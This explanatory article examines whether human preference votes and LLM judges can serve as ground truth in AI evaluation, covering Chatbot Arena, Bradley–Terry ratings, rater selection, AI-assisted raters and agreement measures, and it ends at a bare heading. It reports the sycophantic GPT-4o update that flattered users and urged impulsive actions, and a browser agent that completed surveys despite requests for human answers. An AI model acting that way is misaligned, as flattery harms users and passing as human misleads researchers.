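# Validity of human preference data and LLM judges as ground truth for AI evaluation

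## What it means to treat ratings as ground truth

Preference data record which of two or more AI answers a person chose, or how highly the person rated one. Evaluators collect them because many requests to AI systems, such as for advice or a poem, have no answer key. Because human rating is slow and expensive, evaluators also use LLM judges (or autograders), which are language models that grade or compare AI outputs. Judgments from people or LLMs can then serve as ground truth, the labels treated as correct when someone scores a system or checks another judge. Whether they should depends on the construct, which is the quality the evaluation is meant to measure, such as factual accuracy or usefulness.

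### One comparison and two verdicts

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a case in which a person disagreed with GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, about which of two responses was better. The prompt asked for four headlines about a discovery in renewable bio-energy that were catchy, scientifically accurate and careful with the ethical dilemmas. Assistant A worked ethics into its headlines, while Assistant B left ethics out and offered lines such as "Bio-Energy Breakthrough Gives Hope to Earth's Future". GPT-4 chose A because it addressed ethics, but the person had not chosen A.

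Anyone who wants to measure instruction-following will agree with GPT-4 here, while an editor looking for a headline may well agree with the person. Scoring that uses human votes as ground truth counts GPT-4's answer as wrong regardless of what the evaluation is meant to measure.

The human vote came from a web page that showed the prompt and both answers without naming the models. Raters, mostly graduate students who earned $20 for judging 20 questions, picked the better answer or a tie. Voting is less controlled on Chatbot Arena, a public website that the research group LMSYS opened in 2023. Visitors type any prompt, read answers from two anonymous models side by side, and can keep chatting until one seems better. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the buttons that end the exchange: one for each answer, one for a tie and one for "both are bad". The site reveals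 the models' names only after the vote.

A program pastes the user's question and both answers into a fixed set of instructions and sends only this text to the LLM judge. Zheng and colleagues told GPT-4 to weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, disregard length and order, write a short explanation, and end with a code letter for A, B or a tie, which the program extracts. Judges tend to favour an answer because of its position, which is called position bias, so the program swaps the answers and asks again. An answer wins only if it wins in both orders, and if the two verdicts conflict, the program records a tie.

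Other designs ask the judge to grade a single answer from 1 to 10 instead of comparing two, or give it a reference solution. In a test on ten maths questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary instructions and in 3 of 20 with a reference answer.

### Choices and scores

Grading a single answer (an absolute rating) requires a different judgment from picking the better of two (a pairwise choice). *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) models the difference with a voter who perceives two answers as having qualities q_a and q_b, and who has a threshold r that an answer must reach to be acceptable. The voter prefers A if q_a exceeds q_b, which only requires comparing the two answers on the screen. Rejecting both requires that the larger of q_a and q_b fall below r,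 a standard the voter has to supply. Voters who click Arena's "both are bad" button are therefore giving an absolute rating, even though the interface is pairwise.

Chiang and colleagues chose pairwise votes because they saw no way to get so many different users to grade on the same scale. One person's 7 may be another's 9, even if both would choose the same answer. But votes carry less information than scores, since a vote for A doesn't show whether A was excellent or only the less bad of two poor answers. The number of possible pairs also grows quickly, from 45 for ten systems to 1,225 for fifty, which is one reason to score answers separately. Zheng and colleagues warn, however, that single scores can miss small differences between two answers and are likely to change more than pairwise results when the judge model is replaced.

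### From votes to a rating

A leaderboard reduces thousands of votes to one number per model. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, which leaderboards commonly report on the Elo scale familiar from chess. Each system has a rating R, and the probability that a voter prefers A to B depends only on the gap between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

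Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of being preferred over the other. A lead of 100 points raises the higher-rated model's chance to about 64%, a lead of 200 to about 76%, and a lead of 400 to about 91%. Adding 500 points to every rating would change none of these probabilities, so a rating of 1,200 is meaningful only in comparison with other ratings.

Statisticians estimate ratings by maximum likelihood, which means finding the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. If A won 64 of 100 votes against B, the best fit puts A 100 points above B. With many models, one set of ratings has to fit all the pairs at once. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the formula predicts that A beats C 76% of the time, even if A and C never met. This lets a leaderboard rank systems that have few direct contests, but it relies on a strong assumption. If voters preferred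 A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of ratings could represent those preferences. Chiang and colleagues use error bars that remain valid when the formula is wrong, but those bars surround the best-fitting ratings, which may still describe the votes badly.

Chatbot Arena first used online Elo, which updates two ratings after every contest and so gives recent results more weight. This suits chess players, whose skill changes over time. LMSYS had the full record of votes and expected most models to stay fixed, so it switched to Bradley–Terry, in which vote order doesn't matter. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) also states that a tie counts as half a win and half a loss. The 64% for a 100-point lead therefore includes half of the ties.

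The switch forced LMSYS to separate two versions of GPT-4 whose votes it had pooled. The March 2023 version was rated 1,201 and the June version 1,152, a gap that predicts a 57% score for the March version against the June one. At first, LMSYS could not tell whether people really preferred the March version, whether the site's users had changed over the summer, or whether the two versions had faced unfairly different opponents. It put the March version back online to collect new votes.

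### Where the labels go

LMArena, the company that grew out of the LMSYS project, has published the code behind its leaderboards, which still use the Bradley–Terry method. According to Arena's *FAQ*, AI companies also enter unreleased models under codenames, and voters' feedback can influence which of them move forward.

In April 2025, OpenAI relied on user ratings when it decided to release an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts that the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. The company sided with the users and launched the update, then began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an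 additional reward signal in training the update. It thinks this probably amplified the problem, which would also make user approval a poor test for it.

Preference data enter training more systematically through reward models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer trains a reward model to predict which answers raters prefer, then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that Bradley–Terry is harder to apply here than on a leaderboard. A leaderboard needs one rating for each chatbot, whereas a reward model treats each combination of prompt and answer as a separate player and must predict scores for combinations that nobody has compared. A reward model can also act as a judge. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test set for judges, counts the answer with the higher score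 as the preferred one.

Researchers also use human preferences to validate LLM judges. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) explicitly treats Arena votes as ground truth when it measures how closely judge models match human opinion. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Norman, Rivera and Hughes checked 21 judges, some of them released that year, against 2,391 expert comparisons from a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues. A flaw in those labels would affect the scores of all 21 judges.

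### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result, and validity is how well it captures the construct it is meant to capture. A measurement can be reliable without being valid. If a bathroom scale reads three kilograms too high, a person who weighs 70 kilograms will see about 73 every time, and averaging more readings will only give a more precise estimate of 73. More votes on a leaderboard likewise give a more precise estimate of whatever voters respond to, whether or not that is the construct the leaderboard is meant to measure.

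A scale with a constant three-kilogram error still measures a week's weight loss correctly, because the error cancels. Pairwise choices cancel a rater's general harshness in the same way, since it applies to both answers. An error that affects only one answer does not cancel. Norman and colleagues give the extreme case of a judge that always picks the answer in position A, whose verdicts would be perfectly repeatable but carry no information about quality.

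Human raters can be consistently wrong in a less visible way. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of the word "helpful", which one rater reads as informative and another as emotionally supportive. If the evaluator meant emotionally supportive, the first rater will consistently rate the wrong construct, and repeating the question a month later will not reveal the error. To find it, the evaluator has to compare ratings across raters or ask them what they thought the word meant.

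### How LLM judges gained acceptance

In early 2023, people strongly preferred chat-trained models to the base models they were built from, but the two scored nearly the same on standard tests such as MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Zheng and colleagues proposed measuring human preference directly and using GPT-4 as a cheap substitute for human raters. To check GPT-4's judgments, they wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, and collected answers from six models. Fifty-eight people cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of those answers, and GPT-4 judged the pairs too. A second check used 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. Zheng and colleagues defined agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen judges from the groups being compared give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question.

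| Who is compared | With ties (chance 33%) | Without ties (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a human, MT-Bench first turn | 66% | 85% |
| Two humans, MT-Bench first turn | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 and a human, MT-Bench second turn | 66% | 85% |
| Two humans, MT-Bench second turn | 67% | 82% |
| GPT-4 and a human, Chatbot Arena | 64% | 87% |

The paper became known for the over 80% agreement in the right-hand column, the same level as between humans. That column excludes every vote where either side declared a tie or where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers were swapped. This removed more than a third of the first-turn votes, cutting them from 1,343 to 859. A rough estimate from the published counts is that GPT-4 and the human agreed on about a third of the excluded votes, and two humans on little more than a quarter, so when one side found no winner, the other usually named one.

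GPT-4 agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other under both ways of counting, but the agreement rate exceeds 80% only among comparisons where both sides pick a winner.

Parity with humans is also easier to reach than it sounds. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs agrees, so human agreement is one third, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. Zheng and colleagues point this out and add a stricter comparison with how often a person agrees with the majority verdict, which is the most that GPT-4 could achieve. On the first turn, GPT-4 fell well short of that limit with ties included, at 66% against 81%. Without ties, it reached 85% against a limit of 90%.

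The choice of models also raised the average agreement rates. GPT-4 agreed with humans about 70% of the time on closely matched models and nearly 100% of the time on lopsided pairs, and the six models ranged from GPT-4 itself down to LLaMA-13B, a base model without chat training. An evaluator choosing between two close competitors should expect agreement nearer 70%, even with ties excluded.

When a rater's choice differed from GPT-4's, as in the bio-energy example, the website showed the rater GPT-4's explanation. Raters found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Zheng and colleagues took this as a sign that GPT-4 may help people judge better. That is possible, but raters might respond the same way to a persuasive explanation of a wrong verdict.

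LLM judges gained acceptance quickly. In June 2023, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* placed GPT-4's grades on the public leaderboard next to ratings from 42,000 human votes. In 2026, Norman and colleagues called LLM judges the dominant way to evaluate language models. They still report agreement without ties, but they drop only the items that the human called a tie, and they also report a much lower chance-corrected figure.

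### The chain of assumptions

Ghafouri and colleagues identify three assumptions behind RLHF that apply equally to evaluation: people have a preference about the answers, the rating task captures it, and combining the votes recovers that preference when people disagree. Using an LLM judge also requires assuming that its verdicts match the human ones. Reusing labels from last year requires assuming that nothing relevant has changed since.

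The assumption that people hold a preference is plausible when one answer is clearly better, but less safe for questions of value or taste. Ghafouri and colleagues point to survey research from the 1960s in which people answered the same political question months apart and gave nearly unrelated replies, apparently because many had no opinion to report. Similarly, a rater scoring a routine greeting may have no preference but must still give a score.

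How well a rating task captures raters' preferences depends on what they have time to notice. Chiang and colleagues asked experts to rejudge a sample of Arena contests, checking facts with a search engine for three to five minutes per item. Arena voters agreed with individual experts 73% to 83% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. Those voters may well have preferred the answers they chose, but they might not have if they had spent five minutes checking the facts.

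Aggregating votes can hide the fact that every voter has a preference. If half the voters want short answers and choose A, and the other half want detail and choose B, Bradley–Terry gives A and B equal ratings, as it would if nobody could tell them apart.

The agreement figures from 2023 measure only how often the judge reproduces human verdicts and don't show which models its errors favour. A judge that disagrees with 15% of the votes may still rank the models correctly if its errors are spread evenly, but it may put the wrong model first if they favour a single one. Even a judge that matched every vote would reproduce the voters' oversights along with their preferences.

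Absolute ratings are the most likely to drift over time. Chen and colleagues found that Arena voters increasingly called both answers bad for the same pairs of unchanged models, while their choices between the two answers held steady in 2024.

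## Deciding what is being measured and who should rate it

Raters may interpret "helpful" differently, so evaluators can give them a guide that makes the question more specific. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes a guide for contractors who rate ChatGPT's replies to real users. Under this guide, an excellent response reflects an understanding of the user's intent, is helpful and accurate, and has a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". The contractors read the prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique several responses. The summary shows when a rater has misread the prompt, which would otherwise look like an unusual preference. But the guide still uses "helpful" to define a good response, and raters may disagree about how much warmth is appropriate.

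### Writing criteria that raters can apply

A usable criterion describes something a rater can find in the answer. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) collected criteria for chatbot answers about nutrition and algebra from five dietitians, five maths teachers, ten people who had used such services, and five LLMs. For a question about breakfast cereal, one dietitian wrote that recommended cereals should contain less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and protein. Two people checking an answer against those numbers should rarely disagree. One LLM instead required a "detailed assessment" of the added sugars, which leaves each rater to decide how much detail is enough.

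In one study, every group wrote criteria twice, first after reading only the prompt and again after seeing three answers to it. In the second round, all the groups moved towards features present in the answers. An evaluator who writes criteria only while reading outputs may therefore overlook something that every output lacks. It is safer to draft criteria from the prompt, revise them on a few sample outputs, and fix the wording before the main round of rating.

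Translation researchers have a more exact scheme. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), professional translators highlighted each error and recorded its severity and its category, such as accuracy, fluency or style. A major error normally carries a penalty of 5 points and a minor one 1 point, so a translation with one major error scores worse than one with three minor errors. If the penalty for a major error were only 2 points, the order would reverse. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 and chose 5 because it gave stable rankings while still separating the systems. They chose it for statistical reasons, and a publisher of medicine leaflets might want a larger penalty for accuracy errors. The publisher could recalculate the scores from the recorded errors without having the translations rated again.

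### What one overall preference leaves out

Raters who give one overall preference weigh several qualities but don't report how much each one counted. If a rater chooses a friendly answer with a false claim over a stiff but accurate one, the vote doesn't show whether they missed the false claim or cared more about tone.

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) asked people to chat with two anonymous models at once and compare them overall and on four qualities. Among 28 models, Grok 3 ranked second for task performance and reasoning but eighth for communication style. Magistral Medium ranked second for how smoothly it handled the conversation, seventh for task performance and twelfth for trust, ethics and safety. A company that wanted strong reasoning would therefore choose a different model from one that mainly wanted smooth conversation.

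People declared a tie in 10% of overall comparisons but in 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety. An overall vote is therefore weak evidence of which model is safer. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may be similarly safe or that ordinary conversations rarely test safety. More than 70% of the chats were requests for information. Evaluators who add a separate safety question also need some prompts that could elicit unsafe responses.

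### One judge compared with two panels

Even with written criteria, the result can depend on who does the rating. *SummEval* (2020) collected ratings of 1,600 summaries, which 16 summarisation systems produced from the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The experts' average scores had almost no correlation with the crowdworkers' average scores.

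*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) tested what this means for an LLM judge. The judges were six versions of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model, ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Each judge received the article, the summary and a criterion, and was told to reply with one digit. The score was the average of the digits 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, so a probability split evenly between 4 and 5 would give 4.5. The table shows the largest judge's results as correlations, where 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

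| Quality | Judge and experts | Judge and crowd | Experts and crowd | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

Validating this judge against the experts would show moderate agreement with humans, but validating it against the crowd would show almost none. A stronger judge probably would not remove this difference. The average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest Qwen model to 0.55 for the largest, while the correlation with the crowd never exceeded about 0.05. The experts' ratings predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the largest judge's did.

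The crowdworkers agreed with one another, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. The reliability of their average ratings was 0.82 to 0.83, compared with 0.71 to 0.96 for the experts, where 1 means that a second panel of the same kind would reproduce the averages perfectly. Calculating an agreement ceiling, the highest correlation a judge can be expected to reach given the noise in a panel's ratings, would therefore not have revealed a problem with either panel.

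Narayanan's diagnostic is the share of rating variance due to which system wrote the summary, called eta squared (η²). With 100 summaries per system, it is:

η² = 100 × Σ(system average − overall average)² / Σ(individual score − overall average)²

The first sum runs over the 16 systems and the second over all 1,600 summaries. η² would be 0 if all systems had the same average score, and 1 if the systems differed but each received the same score for all its summaries. Random scores would give about 0.009, because averages of 100 scores differ slightly by chance. The experts' ratings gave 0.18 to 0.34, depending on which quality they rated. The crowd's ratings gave 0.006 to 0.012, which is no better than chance, so they could not support a ranking of the 16 systems.

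The source article accounted for 11% to 16% of the variance in the crowd's ratings, compared with about 6% expected by chance. Narayanan concludes that crowdworkers responded to something shared by all 16 summaries of an article. But about 83% of the variance in the crowd's average ratings was reliable, so the article explains only a small part of what the crowdworkers agreed on. Summary length explains almost none of that agreement. A general impression of quality doesn't explain it either, since the crowd's overall scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the experts' scores.

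An error in the data could produce the same pattern. If each set of crowd scores had been matched with the wrong summary of the right article, the crowdworkers would still agree with one another, but differences between systems would disappear. Narayanan checked the number of ratings and reproduced published agreement figures, but neither check would reveal such a mix-up. There is no direct evidence of one.

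The study is also limited to one dataset, one family of judges and one prompt template. The experts rated in two rounds and saw one another's first scores before the second, while the crowdworkers rated once and independently, so the difference in procedure may have caused some of the gap. The study doesn't prove that either panel is right. Even a high η² wouldn't prove it, because summary length alone has an η² of 0.34, about as high as the experts' best result, so a panel that simply rewarded longer summaries could also get a high η².

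Narayanan looked for other datasets on which to repeat the comparison. Of 13 that researchers use to validate judges, only *SummEval* had everything needed to compare two panels summary by summary. Some have only one panel, and others don't publish individual ratings. The preference datasets HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 include only the three ratings closest to each other out of as many as five. Anyone commissioning new ratings can allow this comparison by storing each score with the rater's ID and panel.

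### The precedent in machine translation

In 2018, researchers claimed, based on ratings by bilingual crowdworkers, that machine translation of Chinese news into English had reached human parity. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) identified the choice of raters as one possible weakness of that claim. The studies that had supported using crowdworkers involved older systems, whose errors were easier to notice.

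Freitag and colleagues compared crowdworkers with professional translators on the same 0-to-6 scale. Both groups rated eight machine translations and two human ones from Chinese to English. The crowdworkers ranked a machine translation first and the human translations second and seventh, while the professionals ranked both human translations at the top. This comparison isolates the effect of the choice of raters better than *SummEval* does because both groups used the same scale, although each passage received three professional ratings and only one crowd rating. Most automatic metrics also agreed with the professionals' error-based rankings better than the contest's original human scores did. Narayanan found a similar pattern with LLM judges five years later.

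### Experts or ordinary users

Experts are better raters when an answer can look right and still be wrong. In the study by Szymanski and colleagues, dietitians specified protein levels and safe rates of weight loss, and one ruled out recommending ketogenic diets or intermittent fasting. Few people seeking nutrition advice would know to check for these.

Ordinary users are better raters when the construct is their own experience of the answer. The lay participants in the same study wanted plain language, clear headings and food they could afford. For a question about Crohn's disease, a dietitian gave a formula for daily fluid intake, while a lay participant wanted the answer to begin by explaining the disease. Experts can only guess whether patients will follow an explanation, so testing this requires patients. The study had only five experts and five lay participants in each field, so it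 illustrates these differences without showing how common they are.

An evaluation of a nutrition chatbot could ask dietitians to rate safety and patients to rate clarity, and report the two scores separately. If it averaged them, an answer with 5 for clarity and 1 for safety would tie with one with the scores reversed.

If an evaluation is meant to predict which product people will choose, it should measure users' preferences, even when those preferences rest on factual mistakes. Preferences become misleading when the evaluator presents them as evidence of accuracy or safety. OpenAI made a similar mistake when it trusted users' approval of its flattering GPT-4o update. An LLM judge validated only on lay votes is also unreliable evidence of accuracy on specialist work, because laypeople may prefer answers that are wrong.

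### Age, nationality and culture

An evaluator who chooses ordinary users must also decide which ones. Petrova and colleagues recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK through Prolific, a company that sells access to research participants and employs all three authors. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium ranked first in the US and second in the UK among people aged 18 to 34, but fifth and tenth among people aged 55 and over.

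Petrova and colleagues used census data to weight the groups of raters and produce a population-wide ranking. If people over 55 made up 15% of raters but 35% of adults, their preferences would count for 35% of the result. The weighted ranking describes the adult population better, but it can still be wrong for a product aimed at teenagers or pensioners.

Some of the differences between groups may be noise. Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, and 28 models form 378 possible pairs, so each group averaged only about five to seven comparisons per pair. Many lower-ranked models were too close to separate, so a small change in votes could move a model several places. People also chose their own topics, so older participants may have preferred different models because they asked about different things. An evaluator would have to give every group the same prompts to rule this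 out.

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) describes a case where raters' demographics mattered little. For each written scenario, ten people from a pool of 550 chose between two possible actions. People of different nationalities, ages and genders were about equally inclined to choose actions that expressed a given trait. However, this result compares averages across many scenarios, and two groups can have the same average while disagreeing about particular scenarios.

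Choosing raters from a particular country does not necessarily produce a national standard. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), three people from each of four countries compared two chatbots' answers for children on 50 examples per country. Raters from the same country often disagreed, more in some countries than in others, so the study reports each rater's choices separately. Three people are too few to represent a country, even if they all agree.

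### Raters who use AI

Choosing the right panel is of little use if its members let a chatbot do the rating. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, June 2023) gave the first estimate of how common chatbot use was on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks. The researchers paid workers to summarise medical abstracts and trained a classifier to distinguish human summaries from ChatGPT's. It flagged 15 to 21 of the 46 summaries (33% to 46%), depending on the threshold for flagging. The researchers also recorded keystrokes, and at the stricter threshold the classifier flagged none of the five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything.

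By 2025, how often survey participants used AI depended heavily on the platform. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones on two platforms in July and August 2025, admitting only people with approval rates above 98%. They suspected AI use by 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk. They had no independent proof of who had used AI, and about 41% of the MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some were working together. People are also more tempted to use AI when they have to write answers than when they only choose between two buttons, so these rates do not apply directly to preference ratings.

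Some workers also use AI for the kind of tasks that produce ratings. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, often to evaluate AI outputs, and 44 had noticed AI-generated responses. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), contractors on OpenAI projects said that employers had removed colleagues for using AI. Their accounts don't show how often this happens.

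AI-assisted ratings can make an LLM judge look better than it is. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people labelled texts, some of them with an LLM's suggestions on screen. The suggestions didn't make people faster, but they made them more confident and moved their labels towards the model's. When the researchers used the assisted labels to grade the model, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, rose by as much as 0.56 for some labels. A judge's score would rise in the same way if raters consulted it, or a similar model, before voting.

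Xu and Malkin's best evidence of AI use was that some participants copied survey questions and pasted in long passages from elsewhere. Open-ended attention checks also helped. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of 46 suspected AI users named a scientist, but only one of the other participants did. Ordinary attention checks, which tell people to select a particular option, are easy for an LLM to pass.

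Speed is a less dependable sign of AI use. Among the researchers who told Velutharambath and colleagues that they had seen AI-written answers, almost two thirds cited unusually fast work, and reviewers on the OpenAI projects also look for it. But the people Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI took a median of about ten minutes, compared with about six for the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but it suggests that setting a minimum time would miss many suspected AI users.

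Many of these methods need written text, which raters don't produce when they only click A or B. Evaluators can ask for a short reason with each choice. They can also record when a rater copies the item being judged. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) did this, and also banned AI use and blocked automated browser agents. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes comparing workers' answers with one another and with answers from LLMs. If two workers agree only where a chatbot would have given both the same answer, their agreement is weak evidence of human judgment.

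Attempts to stop participants from using AI have had mixed results. On Prolific, suspected use fell from 8% to zero when participants were asked not to use AI, but with 50 people in each group, the difference could have been due to chance. Blocking copy and paste on MTurk left many one-word or irrelevant answers. Requests for human answers stopped some browser agents, which can fill in a survey without human help. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin tested three agents on a survey containing such a request. Claude and Gemini refused in all 30 attempts each, while Perplexity's agent completed the survey in 7 of 30.

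Evaluators must then decide what to do with suspicious ratings. Reviewers on the OpenAI projects may not use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable, and are told to judge the overall pattern of someone's work. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI-written answers, 25 excluded at least some of those answers, while six kept some without special treatment. Exclusion can remove honest people whose work only looks suspicious. Evaluators can check whether their conclusion depends on the flagged ratings by calculating the result with and without them.

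## Measuring how far raters agree

After choosing a panel and dealing with suspicious ratings, an evaluator can measure how far the remaining raters agree. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label. With more than two raters, the evaluator averages it over all pairs.

Some agreement happens by chance. Two people who toss coins to choose between A and B will agree on about half of the items. If each instead chooses A at random 90% of the time, they will agree on about 82%, because both choose A on 81% of items and both choose B on 1%. Raw agreement of 80% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the raters chose each label.

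### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures agreement between two raters after subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance if each rater chose A and B at their actual rates but without regard to the item. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when their agreement equals p_e, and negative when it is lower than p_e.

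The table shows two pairs of raters, each of whom judged 100 comparisons.

| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 50 | 75 |
| Both choose B | 30 | 5 |
| Only the first rater chooses A | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second rater chooses A | 10 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 52% | 74.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.58 | 0.22 |

In the first pair, each rater chooses A 60 times and B 40 times. By chance, both would choose A on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of items and B on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so chance agreement is 52%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58. In the second pair, each rater chooses A 85 times and B 15 times, so chance agreement is 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.22.

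The second pair agrees less about B. When one rater chooses B, the other does too in 30 of 40 cases in the first pair, but in only 5 of 15 in the second. If B meant "unsafe", the second pair would be much less reliable at identifying unsafe answers, even though both pairs have the same raw agreement.

### When one label dominates

Kappa depends on the mix of labels in a dataset as well as on the raters' accuracy, so a low kappa does not always mean that the raters are worse. Suppose two raters each choose the correct label, A or B, 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. If the correct label is A for half of the items and B for the other half, the raters agree on 82% of items and kappa is 0.64. If the correct label is B for only 10% of items, the same raters still agree on 82%, but kappa falls to 0.39. Kappas from datasets with different mixes of labels are therefore not directly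 comparable.

Rare labels also make kappa imprecise. In the worked examples, the approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 0.42 to 0.75 for the first pair and from −0.03 to 0.46 for the second.

When raters give nearly every item the same label, kappa is almost useless for judging the raters. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for when a chatbot should use remembered user preferences, two people checked candidate replies and agreed on 97.75% of their judgments. Chance agreement was 97.77%, so kappa was −0.01. In another check, one person accepted all 200 pairs of items and the other accepted 199, which gives a kappa of 0. These raters may be excellent, but they rejected too few items to show whether they would agree on which ones to reject.

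Some researchers switch to another measure when labels are skewed. *RupeeBias* (2026), a study of AI economic guidance in India, uses a prevalence-adjusted kappa, (m × p_o − 1) / (m − 1), where m is the number of labels. With two labels, this is 2p_o − 1, or 0.60 for both pairs in the table. This measure only rescales raw agreement, so it doesn't show the second pair's poor agreement about B. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, describes Gwet's AC1 as more stable under skew. AC1 is 0.62 for the first pair and 0.73 for the second, which reverses their order.

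Evaluators can publish the four counts, since no single coefficient solves this problem. Readers can then calculate any of these measures and see how often the raters agreed on the rarer label. If that label matters, as "unsafe" usually does, evaluators can also add items that are likely to receive it.

### Ordered labels and numerical scores

Cohen's kappa treats all disagreements alike, even on an ordered scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", where raters who choose neighbouring options disagree less than raters who choose opposite ends. Weighted kappa counts larger disagreements more heavily. With quadratic weights, a disagreement of two steps counts four times as much as a disagreement of one.

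In *BLUEPRINT Rebuilding a Legacy* (2026), three people graded the relevance of search results from a system for engineering documents as 0, 1 or 2. Two pairs of raters each agreed on about 77% of results, but their kappas were 0.51 and 0.36 because the pairs used the grades in different proportions. Quadratic weighting raised the kappas to 0.69 and 0.49.

Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters, for ordered scales and when some ratings are missing. It compares disagreement in the data with disagreement expected by chance:

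α = 1 − D_o / D_e

The evaluator first chooses a distance between labels, such as 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, or the squared difference between two scores. D_o is the average distance between ratings of the same item, and D_e is the average distance between ratings drawn from the whole dataset regardless of item. For the two worked examples, alpha is 0.59 and 0.22, almost the same as kappa. The two measures can differ slightly because alpha pools both raters' labels to calculate chance agreement, while kappa keeps them separate, although James calls them equivalent for two raters with no missing labels.

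For numerical scores, researchers often report correlation, which can hide a difference in harshness. If one rater gives three answers 1, 2 and 3, and another gives them 3, 4 and 5, their correlation is a perfect 1, although they never give the same score. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for absolute agreement takes this difference into account. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, use a version that divides the variation in scores into differences between items, differences between raters and remaining error:

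ICC = V_items / (V_items + V_raters + V_error)

In the example, V_items is 1, V_raters is 2 and V_error is 0, so the ICC is 0.33. Another version of the ICC leaves out V_raters and gives 1. It suits cases where the same people score every system, because their harshness affects all systems equally. The absolute version, which includes V_raters, is safer if different people score different systems or if an answer has to reach a pass mark.

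| Measure | What it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | A first look at any labels | Includes agreement by chance |
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters, unordered labels | Depends on the mix of labels |
| Weighted kappa | Two raters, ordered labels | Also depends on the chosen weights |
| Fleiss' kappa | Three or more raters, with the same number for each item | Depends on the mix of labels |
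| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of raters, missing ratings, ordered scales | Depends on the chosen distance and the mix of labels |
| Correlation | Checking whether raters order items alike | Ignores differences in harshness |
| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores from one rater or a panel | Different versions can give very different results |

### Ties, merged labels and dropped items

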